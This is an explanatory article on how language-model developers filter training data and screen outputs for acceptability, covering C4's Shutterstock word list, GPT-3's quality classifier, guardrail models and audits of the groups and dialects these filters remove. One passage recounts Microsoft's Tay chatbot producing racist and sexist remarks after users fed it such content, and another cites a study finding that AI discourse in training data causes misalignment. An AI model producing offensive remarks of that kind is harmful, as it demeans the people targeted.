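# Filtering Training Data and Ranking Sources by Social Acceptability to Control AI Bias, and the Limits of Doing So

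## How acceptability filters work and what they are meant to prevent

An acceptability filter keeps socially unacceptable material out of an AI system's training data or answers. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, delete web pages that contain obscene words or hateful passages, favor text from respected publishers, and block answers that break a written policy. They want to stop the system from insulting people, repeating prejudices or taking sides in politics. Some governments have also written rules about what a system may learn from and what it may tell its users.

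### From web page to answer

Most of the text used to train a large language model comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first filters check web addresses, before any software examines the wording of a page. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a training collection that starts from almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots. Its pipeline removes every address on a blocklist of adult sites before extracting the text and identifying the language. The blocklist in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) covers 4.6 million domains, and a second rule scores each web address by the suspect words in it. This is a blunt form of source ranking, because it removes pages based on where they were published, regardless of their content.

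Data filters then examine the text itself. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers usually filter for quality, then remove duplicates, then remove toxic text, meaning rude or disrespectful language "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

The filter for the Swiss public model Apertus is unusually well documented. As *Apertus* (2025) explains, the team first removed pages whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away, which cut the English text by about 8% and the rest by about 4%. It then trained classifiers, small models that score text, to recognise toxicity in nine languages. Each training example was rated for five kinds of offence, such as religious bias or violence, and counted as toxic if any rating was above zero. The team then deleted the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores, so the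 share removed was the same however toxic the web pages in that language were. It did not apply the toxicity filter to collections that another classifier had already selected for educational value. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same toxicity filters.

A filter can also change how much a text counts without deleting it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of a filter that discards the lowest-scoring 40% of web text on a topic and repeats the top 5% seven times.

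The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a text but has had little training in answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant: developers show it good answers, train it on comparisons between better and worse answers, and reward it for correct solutions. They can also teach it to refuse certain requests or avoid a certain tone. Xu and colleagues add a last stage for the smaller of their two models, training it to follow a published charter of principles. Correcting a model during post-training is relatively quick. For the largest Olmo 3 model, post-training took about nine days, compared with about 47 for pretraining and its follow-up stages.

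Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and the pages they retrieve have not been through the training data filter. Operators can rank sources again at this stage by choosing which sites the search may use or should prefer.

The last stage is output screening, in which the operator runs a guardrail, a separate model that checks the user's request and the answer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents two versions of a guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba. One judges a complete answer, and the other scores each fragment as it appears, so that the operator can stop an answer before it is finished. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, recommends using similar classifiers to clean training data too, where developers can use a larger and slower model. The same definition of "unacceptable"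 may therefore determine both what a model learns and what its users see.

### Why developers expect filtering to work

Developers filter training data because a language model learns to continue text the way its documents do. If those documents regularly present some group as criminal, the model will assign a high probability to continuations that do the same. Removing the documents should lower that probability.

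Microsoft's chatbot Tay became the standard example of what acceptability filters are meant to prevent. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 to study conversation. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Users fed it racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. At first Tay repeated what people sent it, but eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that it later produced offensive remarks of its own.

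In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued for curated data because text from the web overrepresents dominant viewpoints. Some people have less access to the internet, and others leave sites where they are harassed. They recommended that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document. They distrusted the filters of their day, although people often cite the paper in support of filtering. They thought that removing text after collection would further silence marginal groups, and wanted developers to choose deliberately what to include.

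Recent experiments support the premise only in part. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests it on one topic, writing about AI. A keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data as discussing AI, and the experimenters replaced those documents to compare models trained with and without them. The paper concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment". *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), by contrast, finds that training on the raw pool gives better results than training on filtered collections once the model is large enough and trains for long enough. This weakens the assumption that poor text always makes a poorer model, but it does not settle the case for toxicity filters, because the comparison concerns general performance rather than prejudice.

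### Eight strategies, and less and less said about them

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, went through 55 technical reports on English language models, up to about the end of 2024, and sorted the filtering methods into eight groups:

- Authoritative sources: use only text from established places, as Google did when it trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books.
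- Document seeding: pick pages by a rule of thumb, for instance those that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times.
- Quality-based filtering: drop pages that differ too much from a sample of respected text, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.
- Toxicity classifier: drop text that a model scores as offensive.
- Rule-based filtering: drop text that contains a forbidden word, as Google did for its web corpus C4.
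- URL blacklist: drop whole websites by their address.
- Human-in-the-loop: let people choose the sites or label examples, as in the community hackathons for the BLOOM model.
- Safety policy: filter by the developer's own policy, as Google reports for Gemini.

Seeding, blacklists and the use of authoritative sources are forms of source ranking. Quality-based filtering is similar because it uses respected sources as the standard for good text.

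What a toxicity filter removes depends heavily on which classifier it uses. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several toxicity classifiers over the same Common Crawl samples. One widely used classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that a classifier from the open Dolma corpus flagged as harmful. Two developers who both report that they "removed toxic content" may therefore have removed largely different text.

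Outsiders can seldom check how a model's training data was filtered. In the survey, the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no filtering for harm. Others give it only a generic sentence or two. Stranisci and Hardmeier think developers became more open after the paper by Bender and colleagues, then less open as they moved their efforts to post-training. Developers have since disclosed a little more. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists statements from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, though such statements don't show what the filters deleted. The teams behind Olmo 3 and Apertus have published their whole procedure.

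### Three meanings of bias

People who want to remove "bias" from an AI system may mean any of three things. One is degrading portrayal, where the system describes the members of a group as stupid, dangerous or sexually available. Another is absence or unequal treatment, where a group hardly appears in the data or the system works worse for its members. The third is political slant, a consistent tilt towards one party or doctrine.

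A filter can reduce degrading portrayals of a group while making the group even less represented in the training data. If a developer deletes every sentence that contains a word from a list of sexual terms, this removes much pornography and a good deal of text that treats women as objects, but it also removes harmless sentences about women. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, such a list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men.

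Filtering out hostile portrayals of a group can also remove political views. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences from the web that filters and guardrails had also classified. One sentence accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in masses of foreigners. All three guardrails labelled it unsafe, but one of the students warned that removing it would mean "loss of some political points of view". Deleting such sentences would spare immigrants a hostile portrayal but leave one side of an American political debate less represented. A model trained on the remaining text might then lean the other way, but the study did not test this because it trained no models.

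### Why "acceptable" is hard to define

All of these methods need an acceptability standard, a rule or judgement that marks some content as unfit. But whether a text is acceptable also depends on its context. Someone may shout a slur at a stranger, a court record may quote it as evidence, and members of the insulted group may use it among themselves with pride. A word list treats all three uses alike. A classifier can take the surrounding sentence into account, but it usually has no information about the writer or the intended audience.

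Filtering errors tend to harm the people the filters are meant to protect. Bender and colleagues point out that banning words such as "twink" may remove pornography but also suppresses pages by and for gay men, including those that describe them positively. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues cite later studies in which detection systems misread reclaimed slurs and did worst on texts by the communities at risk.

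Even careful readers can disagree about what a filter is meant to prevent. In the 2026 audit, the annotators marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because sex workers would otherwise vanish from the data. Some similar sentences received opposite verdicts, such as an advertisement for "camgirls" and one for call girls. The two annotators agreed 85% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. They were only two students from one university, and a more varied group might well have disagreed more.

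What counts as acceptable also varies by place and time. Bender and colleagues note that audits of bias tend to start from the categories of American law, such as race and gender, although other societies discriminate along other lines. They also describe how the #MeToo movement changed the common view of sexual conduct by powerful men. Any fixed definition of inappropriate sexual talk will match some people's views and contradict others'. A model that learns from old text may also preserve the norms of the time when it was written, a danger Bender and colleagues call "value-lock".

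The Qwen Team tries to build this disagreement into its guardrail. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a "controversial" label for content whose harm depends on context or policy, and the operator decides whether to treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team's own tests show why one setting is not enough. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the test's labels, the largest version scores 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode on a test set called Aegis, but 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation test set. The people who labelled the two sets evidently had different thresholds for calling content unsafe. However, the team created the "controversial" label by training a stricter and a looser classifier and marking the examples on which they disagreed, so it reflects differences between two versions of one system, which may not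 match the differences between societies.

Somebody has to set the standard for any filter, whether a company, a ministry, a few annotators, or the compiler of a word list that others copied. Filtering may also fail to remove the unwanted conclusion, because developers can delete a statement but leave in the facts from which a model can infer it. For example, an employer can hide applicants' ethnicity from a hiring system but still give it their postcodes. The system may then reject the same people as before, because a postcode can serve as a proxy, meaning permitted information that can reveal what was hidden.

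## The forbidden-word list behind the C4 web corpus

The best-studied word list in language model training comes from the stock image company Shutterstock. Google researchers used it to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web text they built to train the T5 model. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure.

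C4's creators took the Common Crawl text for April 2019, much of which was menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates, and cleaned it with simple rules. They kept only lines that ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. They also dropped every page that contained even one instance of a word on Shutterstock's forbidden list, whatever the rest of the page was about. About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

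Raffel and colleagues said they removed offensive language because it was unlikely to help with the tasks they wanted to test, such as translating sentences and summarising news. They gave the same reason for removing placeholder text and source code.

### A list written for a search box

Shutterstock wrote the list to keep embarrassing suggestions out of its website's autocomplete and recommendations, according to the introduction to its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). The introduction names no individual authors and invites anyone to add words. The list has versions in 27 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. A software catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, dates the project to March 2012, seven years before C4.

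Shutterstock's test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admitted that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures, and that the list was only a best guess. For autocomplete, an overcautious guess does little harm. The word "sex" is on the list, but a customer who wants pictures of a sex education class can still type the phrase in full. C4's filter removed every page containing the word, so T5 never learned from those pages. A list that a photo company had made for a different and much less demanding purpose therefore set the standard of acceptability for a large part of the web.

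### What the list removed from C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, produced versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter, which let them examine the pages it had removed. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, a loss of about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. On average, the removed pages were more than three times as long as those that remained, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The filter is therefore more likely to remove long documents, whatever their subject.

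Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sexual material was the list's obvious target, but the 16 groups that were largely sexual held only 31% of the pages. Some of the other groups consisted of hate speech, while others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care.

The researchers then checked which groups of people the removed pages mentioned. They searched for 22 patterns of identity words, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "women", and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each pattern and removal. This is the logarithm of the ratio between how often a word and a removal coincide and how often they would coincide if they were unrelated. A score of zero means that the filter removed pages with the word no more often than other pages. Words for sexual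 orientation, including "heterosexual", scored highest, and words for race and ethnicity scored lower.

Dodge and colleagues then read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages were offensive or sexual, so most of these removals were correct. The sample is too small to give exact percentages.

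The largest differences concerned dialect. The researchers could not know who had written a page, so they used a statistical model that estimates the variety of English from the wording. Its makers had built it from 60 million tweets with known locations and from US census data on race and ethnicity. The word list removed:

- 42% of the pages that the model classed as African American English
- 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English
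- 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English
- 7.2% of the rest

These figures depend on a model that was trained on tweets and may misclassify web pages. The model may also associate swearing with African American English, in which case some of the 42% would be pornography or abuse from writers of any background.

The word list was also not the main reason C4 contains so little text in these dialects. In the finished corpus, the model classed only 0.07% of pages as African American English and 97.8% as White-aligned. Restoring the removed pages would raise the share of African American English to only about 0.1%.

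The list also affected T5's vocabulary, the fixed set of pieces into which a language model splits text. Google derived T5's English vocabulary from the cleaned corpus, where the listed words never occur, so T5 has to split "sex" into "s" and "ex".

Prejudice remained in C4 after the filtering. Dodge and colleagues gave 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5. Each question made the model choose between people of two ethnicities without any evidence, for instance whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model gave "Jewish" the favorable role in 67% of its comparisons and "Arab" in 37%. C4 showed a similar pattern. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". Two other ways of scoring the words gave gaps of only 1.4 and 2.0 points, and the researchers say they have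 not shown that the text caused the model's answers. But a word list cannot detect a paragraph that portrays a group badly without using obscene words.

The gap also depended on the source. It was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and almost zero in Al Jazeera articles, where words around both groups were mostly negative. Dodge and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce such a bias by choosing websites carefully, but doubt that this would work for many kinds of bias at once.

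"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" advises developers not to use blocklists on web text. It expects models to perform worse on writing by and about the groups whose pages the blocklist removed, but it does not test this by training a model on the unfiltered version.

### How one word can remove mostly harmless pages

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a rule that removes whole pages makes so many mistakes. Suppose a listed word appears on 10,000 pages. On 9,000 of them, such as health leaflets and court reports, it appears once and in an innocent sense. The other 1,000 pages are pornographic and use it five times each. Of the word's 14,000 uses, 64% are innocent, but 90% of the pages the rule removes are harmless. The two percentages differ because the pornographic pages repeat the word.

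A rule based on the word's share of the text would do better here. If every page is 500 words long, the word makes up 0.2% of a harmless page and 1% of a pornographic one, so a threshold of 0.5% separates them. The rule would still make mistakes on real pages, because a 100-word notice that uses the word once also reaches 1%, and a pornographic story told in euphemisms stays below the threshold.

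In some collections a listed word may never be offensive. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) prepared old books and newspapers for training, most from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The word "bitch" appeared often in one set of newspapers, and it always referred to a female dog or another animal. Banning the word there would have wrongly removed every page that contained it.

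### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues compared the Shutterstock list with newer tools. They took 102,727 English documents from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, picked out sentences that mentioned a person's gender or region of origin, and ran seven systems over those sentences.

Four of these were data filters, two of them word lists and two classifiers. The word lists were the Shutterstock list and HateBase, which contains mainly racist and misogynist slurs. The classifiers were the one used to filter the open Dolma corpus and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The other three were guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, published with a safety test called SALAD-Bench.

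A total of 72,659 sentences were flagged by at least one of the four filters. The table gives the percentage of these sentences that each filter flagged, by the group mentioned. "Cisgender" describes people whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
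| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people about 1.5 to almost 2 times as often as those about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than those about men. HateBase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its vocabulary of slurs against other groups.

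The Shutterstock list's 77% figure for transgender people is a share of the sentences that had already triggered at least one filter, not of all sentences about them. If few of the flagged sentences about a group contain slurs or trigger a classifier, the Shutterstock list must account for most of the rest, and its percentage will be high even if sentences about the group seldom trigger any filter. This problem affects the guardrail figures less, because the guardrails were not used to select the sentences, but those figures also apply only to text that some filter had flagged.

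The earlier test by Stranisci and Hardmeier counted all mentions of named people and found far lower removal rates. The Shutterstock list removed 3% of mentions of women with origins in former colonies and 1.6% of mentions of men with such origins. Western women also lost a larger share of mentions than Western men. Both studies found this difference between women and men, but in the earlier test, people with origins in former colonies lost a slightly smaller share of mentions than Westerners.

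The Central American result is the most extreme in the audit. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences about Central America, compared with 26.2% of those about other regions. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as evidence that such systems erase marginalised groups. They don't report how many sentences were about the region, only that each region in the analysis had at least 50, though HateBase's rate of 0.2% implies at least about 400. Rates so close to 100% would be easy to explain if most of the sentences came from a few similar websites, such as a network of pornographic pages. The audit's margins of error would not reveal this, because the audit calculates them as if every sentence were independent. The finding needs to be replicated on another sample before anyone relies on it.

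### Disagreement among filters, guardrails and people

Two systems that each flag very little will agree most of the time by luck, because both pass almost everything. Stranisci and colleagues therefore measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The audit's two student annotators agreed on 85% of their 500 sentences, but both usually chose to keep a sentence, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. They exceeded that by 13 percentage points, out of a possible 28.

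MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60. Meta's Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The Shutterstock word list, from 2012, scored 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, so both agreed more with the list than with Llama Guard 3. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

Stranisci and colleagues take this as a sign that guardrail verdicts still depend on the words in the old list. Another possible explanation is that the list and the guardrails both identify sexual content correctly. Testing the guardrails on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, only one of which contains a listed word, could distinguish between the two explanations, but the audit did not include such a test.

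Guardrails also flag many things that the filters are not designed to detect. The audit ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters, and each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard 3's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard most often flagged non-violent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics. These differences are partly deliberate, since the developers wrote different policies. Llama Guard 3's categories, for example, come from Meta's rules for using its models. But some of the flagged content was of a kind the filters are meant to detect. MD-Judge flagged 2,948 of the sentences for toxic content or harmful portrayals of groups.

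The two students were more lenient than any of this software. For each sentence, they answered whether they would remove it and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 times). For example, the Dolma classifier flagged as toxic a sentence that described scraping a wart to look at the tiny blood clots inside, and a student objected that people with warts would lose health information if it were removed. Other common reasons were that a sentence expressed a political viewpoint (54 sentences) or represented a group (37). Among the sentences they wanted to remove, 35 were invitations to risky behavior, such as an advertisement for cannabis sweets, and only 14 were hate speech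 or discrimination.

These percentages do not mean that nine out of ten removals are errors. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be harder cases than the typical flagged page. The students also judged isolated sentences, whereas a filter like C4's removes whole pages, and a harmless sentence may come from a page that nobody would want to keep. The researchers say that two annotators are enough to show that humans disagree with the software, but too few to capture how judgements vary between cultures.

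### Why developers still use word lists

*From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes how a German research institute built a small language model for mobile phones on a limited budget. The institute started with 4.83 trillion words of web text and ran simple rules and word lists early because these need much less computing than classifiers. The blog post *Negative words can be harmful* makes a similar point about collections of trillions of tokens, although it calls word lists fundamentally problematic and urges readers to replace Shutterstock's outdated list with a newer one.

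A list is also easy to inspect, because anyone can read it, find the word that removed a particular page and argue that it should not be there. Dodge and colleagues could examine C4 so closely because both the list and the rule were public. Classifiers make dialect errors too, and they are harder to check. Arnett and colleagues point out that developers have often filtered with proprietary products whose results outsiders cannot reproduce.

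But someone still has to correct a public list. Ecosyste.ms lists 102 open issues for the Shutterstock project and dates its last change to August 2024. Volunteers have published a successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, because they considered the original abandoned. They merged many lists from the web into one with more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and they say native speakers still need to review it. Under C4's rule, a list of that size would probably remove even more harmless pages.

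Several later open corpora have dropped C4's rule that a single listed word removes a page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) rejected the rule because it removed too much legal and medical text, and relied on checks of web addresses instead. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's rules on punctuation, curly brackets and placeholder text by training small models on the filtered data. The team, which included Colin Raffel, the lead author of the C4 paper, did not test the word list and removed adult content with a blocklist of websites. Their tests measured general ability, so they don't show whether the word list reduces offensive output.

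Other developers have replaced word lists with classifiers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus of about 320 billion tokens. Its makers had a large language model rate 700,000 documents for toxicity and educational value, then trained small classifiers to predict those ratings for the whole corpus.

The Shutterstock list is still in use, but is applied less strictly. Gold and colleagues use its German and English versions, and drop a page only if listed words make up more than 0.5% of the text. In one crawl, this step removed about 0.9% of the pages that reached it, compared with 8% in C4. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the crawl was German and a website blocklist had already removed some pages. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) used the list's entries to search the Apertus training data for potentially harmful passages, without deleting the matches.

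C4 has also stayed in use longer than the method used to clean it. Penedo and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers still often included it in their training data, as Meta did for the first Llama model. The C4 portion of that data still lacks the 30 million pages that the list removed in 2019.

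## GPT-3's quality filter: keeping pages that resemble respected sources

C4's makers removed pages that contained a forbidden word. For GPT-3, the language model it presented in 2020, OpenAI instead chose examples of good text and kept the web pages that resembled them. Because the examples set the standard, OpenAI didn't have to list what was unacceptable.

### The classifier and the sampling rule

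*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that OpenAI built the filter because raw and lightly filtered Common Crawl text tended to be worse than curated collections. OpenAI used Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted as reference texts, and trained a classifier to distinguish them from unfiltered web pages.

The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. It had a weight for each word or short phrase, added up the weights for a page, and turned the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A page scored close to 1 if its vocabulary was typical of the reference texts. False statements or hateful opinions lowered the score only if they came with words that were not typical of those texts.

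OpenAI did not set a fixed cut-off. Under the rule in the paper's appendix, a program draws a random number for each page and keeps the page if

random draw > 1 − score

The draw comes from a Pareto distribution, which yields many small numbers and a few large ones. Its parameter alpha, which OpenAI set to 9, controls how strict the rule is, since a higher alpha makes large draws rarer. In the version OpenAI used, the numbers start at 0. (In the textbook version they start at 1, and every page would pass.) The chance that a draw exceeds x is then (1 + x)⁻⁹. Putting in 1 − score for x gives

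chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% |

The filter is about 84 times as likely to keep a page that scores 0.9 as one that scores 0.2, but it keeps a few pages at every score.

The filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on the reference collections, and used them more heavily. The model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training, but through less than half of the filtered web text. Wikipedia therefore influenced GPT-3 both as training text and as part of the standard for judging other pages.

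Other developers copied the rule. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open training corpus, used an alpha of 3 and kept 24% of the web pages. With the same classifier, OpenAI's value of 9 would have kept 6%. The Pile's makers chose 3 because it left the amount of text they needed.

### Who set the standard

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, looked at who wrote, edited and upvoted the reference texts. These people did not know that they were setting a standard for the rest of the web. Wikipedia has a persistent gender imbalance among its editors, few of whom come from rural areas. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men, 59% were between 18 and 29, 43% called themselves liberal and 19% called themselves conservative. In a public replica of the Reddit collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied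 the most, at 1.5% each.

OpenAI published neither its classifier nor the data behind it, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using public collections of the same kinds of text. Their copy distinguished reference text from ordinary web text with 92% accuracy. They then needed everyday writing whose origin they could trace, and chose school newspapers because each school's address can be matched to census figures. They downloaded 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high schools had published between 2010 and 2019. The schools all used the same website template, so they are not a representative sample.

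Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from places that were richer, more urban and better educated. Taken singly, the effects were small. The average score rose by one percentage point with each of the following:

- a 14-point rise in the urban share of the county's population
- a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a college degree
- a doubling of home values

All the factors in the analysis together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

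GPT-3's sampling rule magnifies small differences in score. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $600,000. Another is in an entirely rural county, where 10% have degrees and the median home costs $150,000. Based on the estimates by Gururangan and colleagues, the urban school's articles would score about 0.12 higher. If the rural articles score 0.30 and the urban ones 0.42, the rule keeps only about 0.8% of the rural articles and 1.6% of the urban ones, or twice the share.

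Subject and tone had larger effects than location. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison between schools did not control for subject, so differences in what the students wrote about may explain part of the gap.

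These results would be less troubling if richer schools published better newspapers and the classifier recognised good writing, so Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores with three human standards. To test for factual reliability, they compared 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site rates as reliable with 7,700 from outlets it rates as unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores. For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for foreign learners, the classifier's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12, where 1 is a perfect match) but depended heavily on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far above essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.

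In a test that used the Pulitzer Prize as a measure of literary merit, the classifier scored winning poetry and plays below winning novels and non-fiction, and even below amateur fan fiction. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the poets, because the classifier had learned from a large collection of books in which novels were common. But this is also the objection to the filter, since its scores measure resemblance to the reference texts rather than merit.

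### Home inspectors and game developers

School newspapers are a narrow genre. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the same question across 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They extracted the owner's interests, occupation and country from that page, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site so that the filters did not judge the self-descriptions. Six were quality filters, including a copy of GPT-3's, and four identified English text.

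If occupation makes no difference, a filter that keeps the top-scoring 10% of all pages should keep about 10% of the pages from each occupation. The GPT-3 copy kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites and 37% of those from game developers' sites. When Lucy and colleagues had the copy remove only the lowest-scoring 10% instead, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages. Changing the reference texts changed which occupations were favored. A classifier trained only on pages linked from Reddit favored game developers even more, and one trained only on Wikipedia favored prize laureates and sopranos.

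Lucy and colleagues concluded that some quality classifiers work like subject filters. Social standing mattered less than the school study might suggest. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but the scores of a country's pages were not significantly related to its economic output. Individuals' pages did better than those of organisations, which the researchers had not expected. The geographical skew came largely from the language tools. One removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because many Asian sites mix English with another language. The study did not cover race or gender, which few people state on such pages.

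### Removal rates for men and women

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured gender differences among the people a text mentions, not among its authors. Besides the word list and toxicity classifiers, they built two small quality classifiers modeled on GPT-3's. One used Wikipedia as its reference and the other used the replica of the Reddit collection. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people with origins in former colonies, including minorities in Western countries.

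| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-based quality filter | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Wikipedia-based quality filter | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The quality filters removed far more than the word list did and, unlike the word list, removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. In the counts behind the table, women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The word list would reduce this to 21.2%. The Reddit-based filter would raise it to 24.7%, even though it would remove a third of all mentions of women.

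Stranisci and Hardmeier reject the explanation that men lost more because they appear in more hateful or obscene passages. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful, so the flagged sentences' share of the text rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia-based filter also kept a larger proportion of flagged sentences than of sentences in general. The toxicity experiments in the next section show that quality filtering can also make a model's output more toxic.

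### The case for quality filters

Developers can reply that they designed these filters to produce more capable models, not to remove prejudice, and the filters often do improve capability. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of selecting web text, cites earlier work in which filtering with classifiers improved results on later tasks. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) notes that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, did better on exam-style questions than models trained on unfiltered collections.

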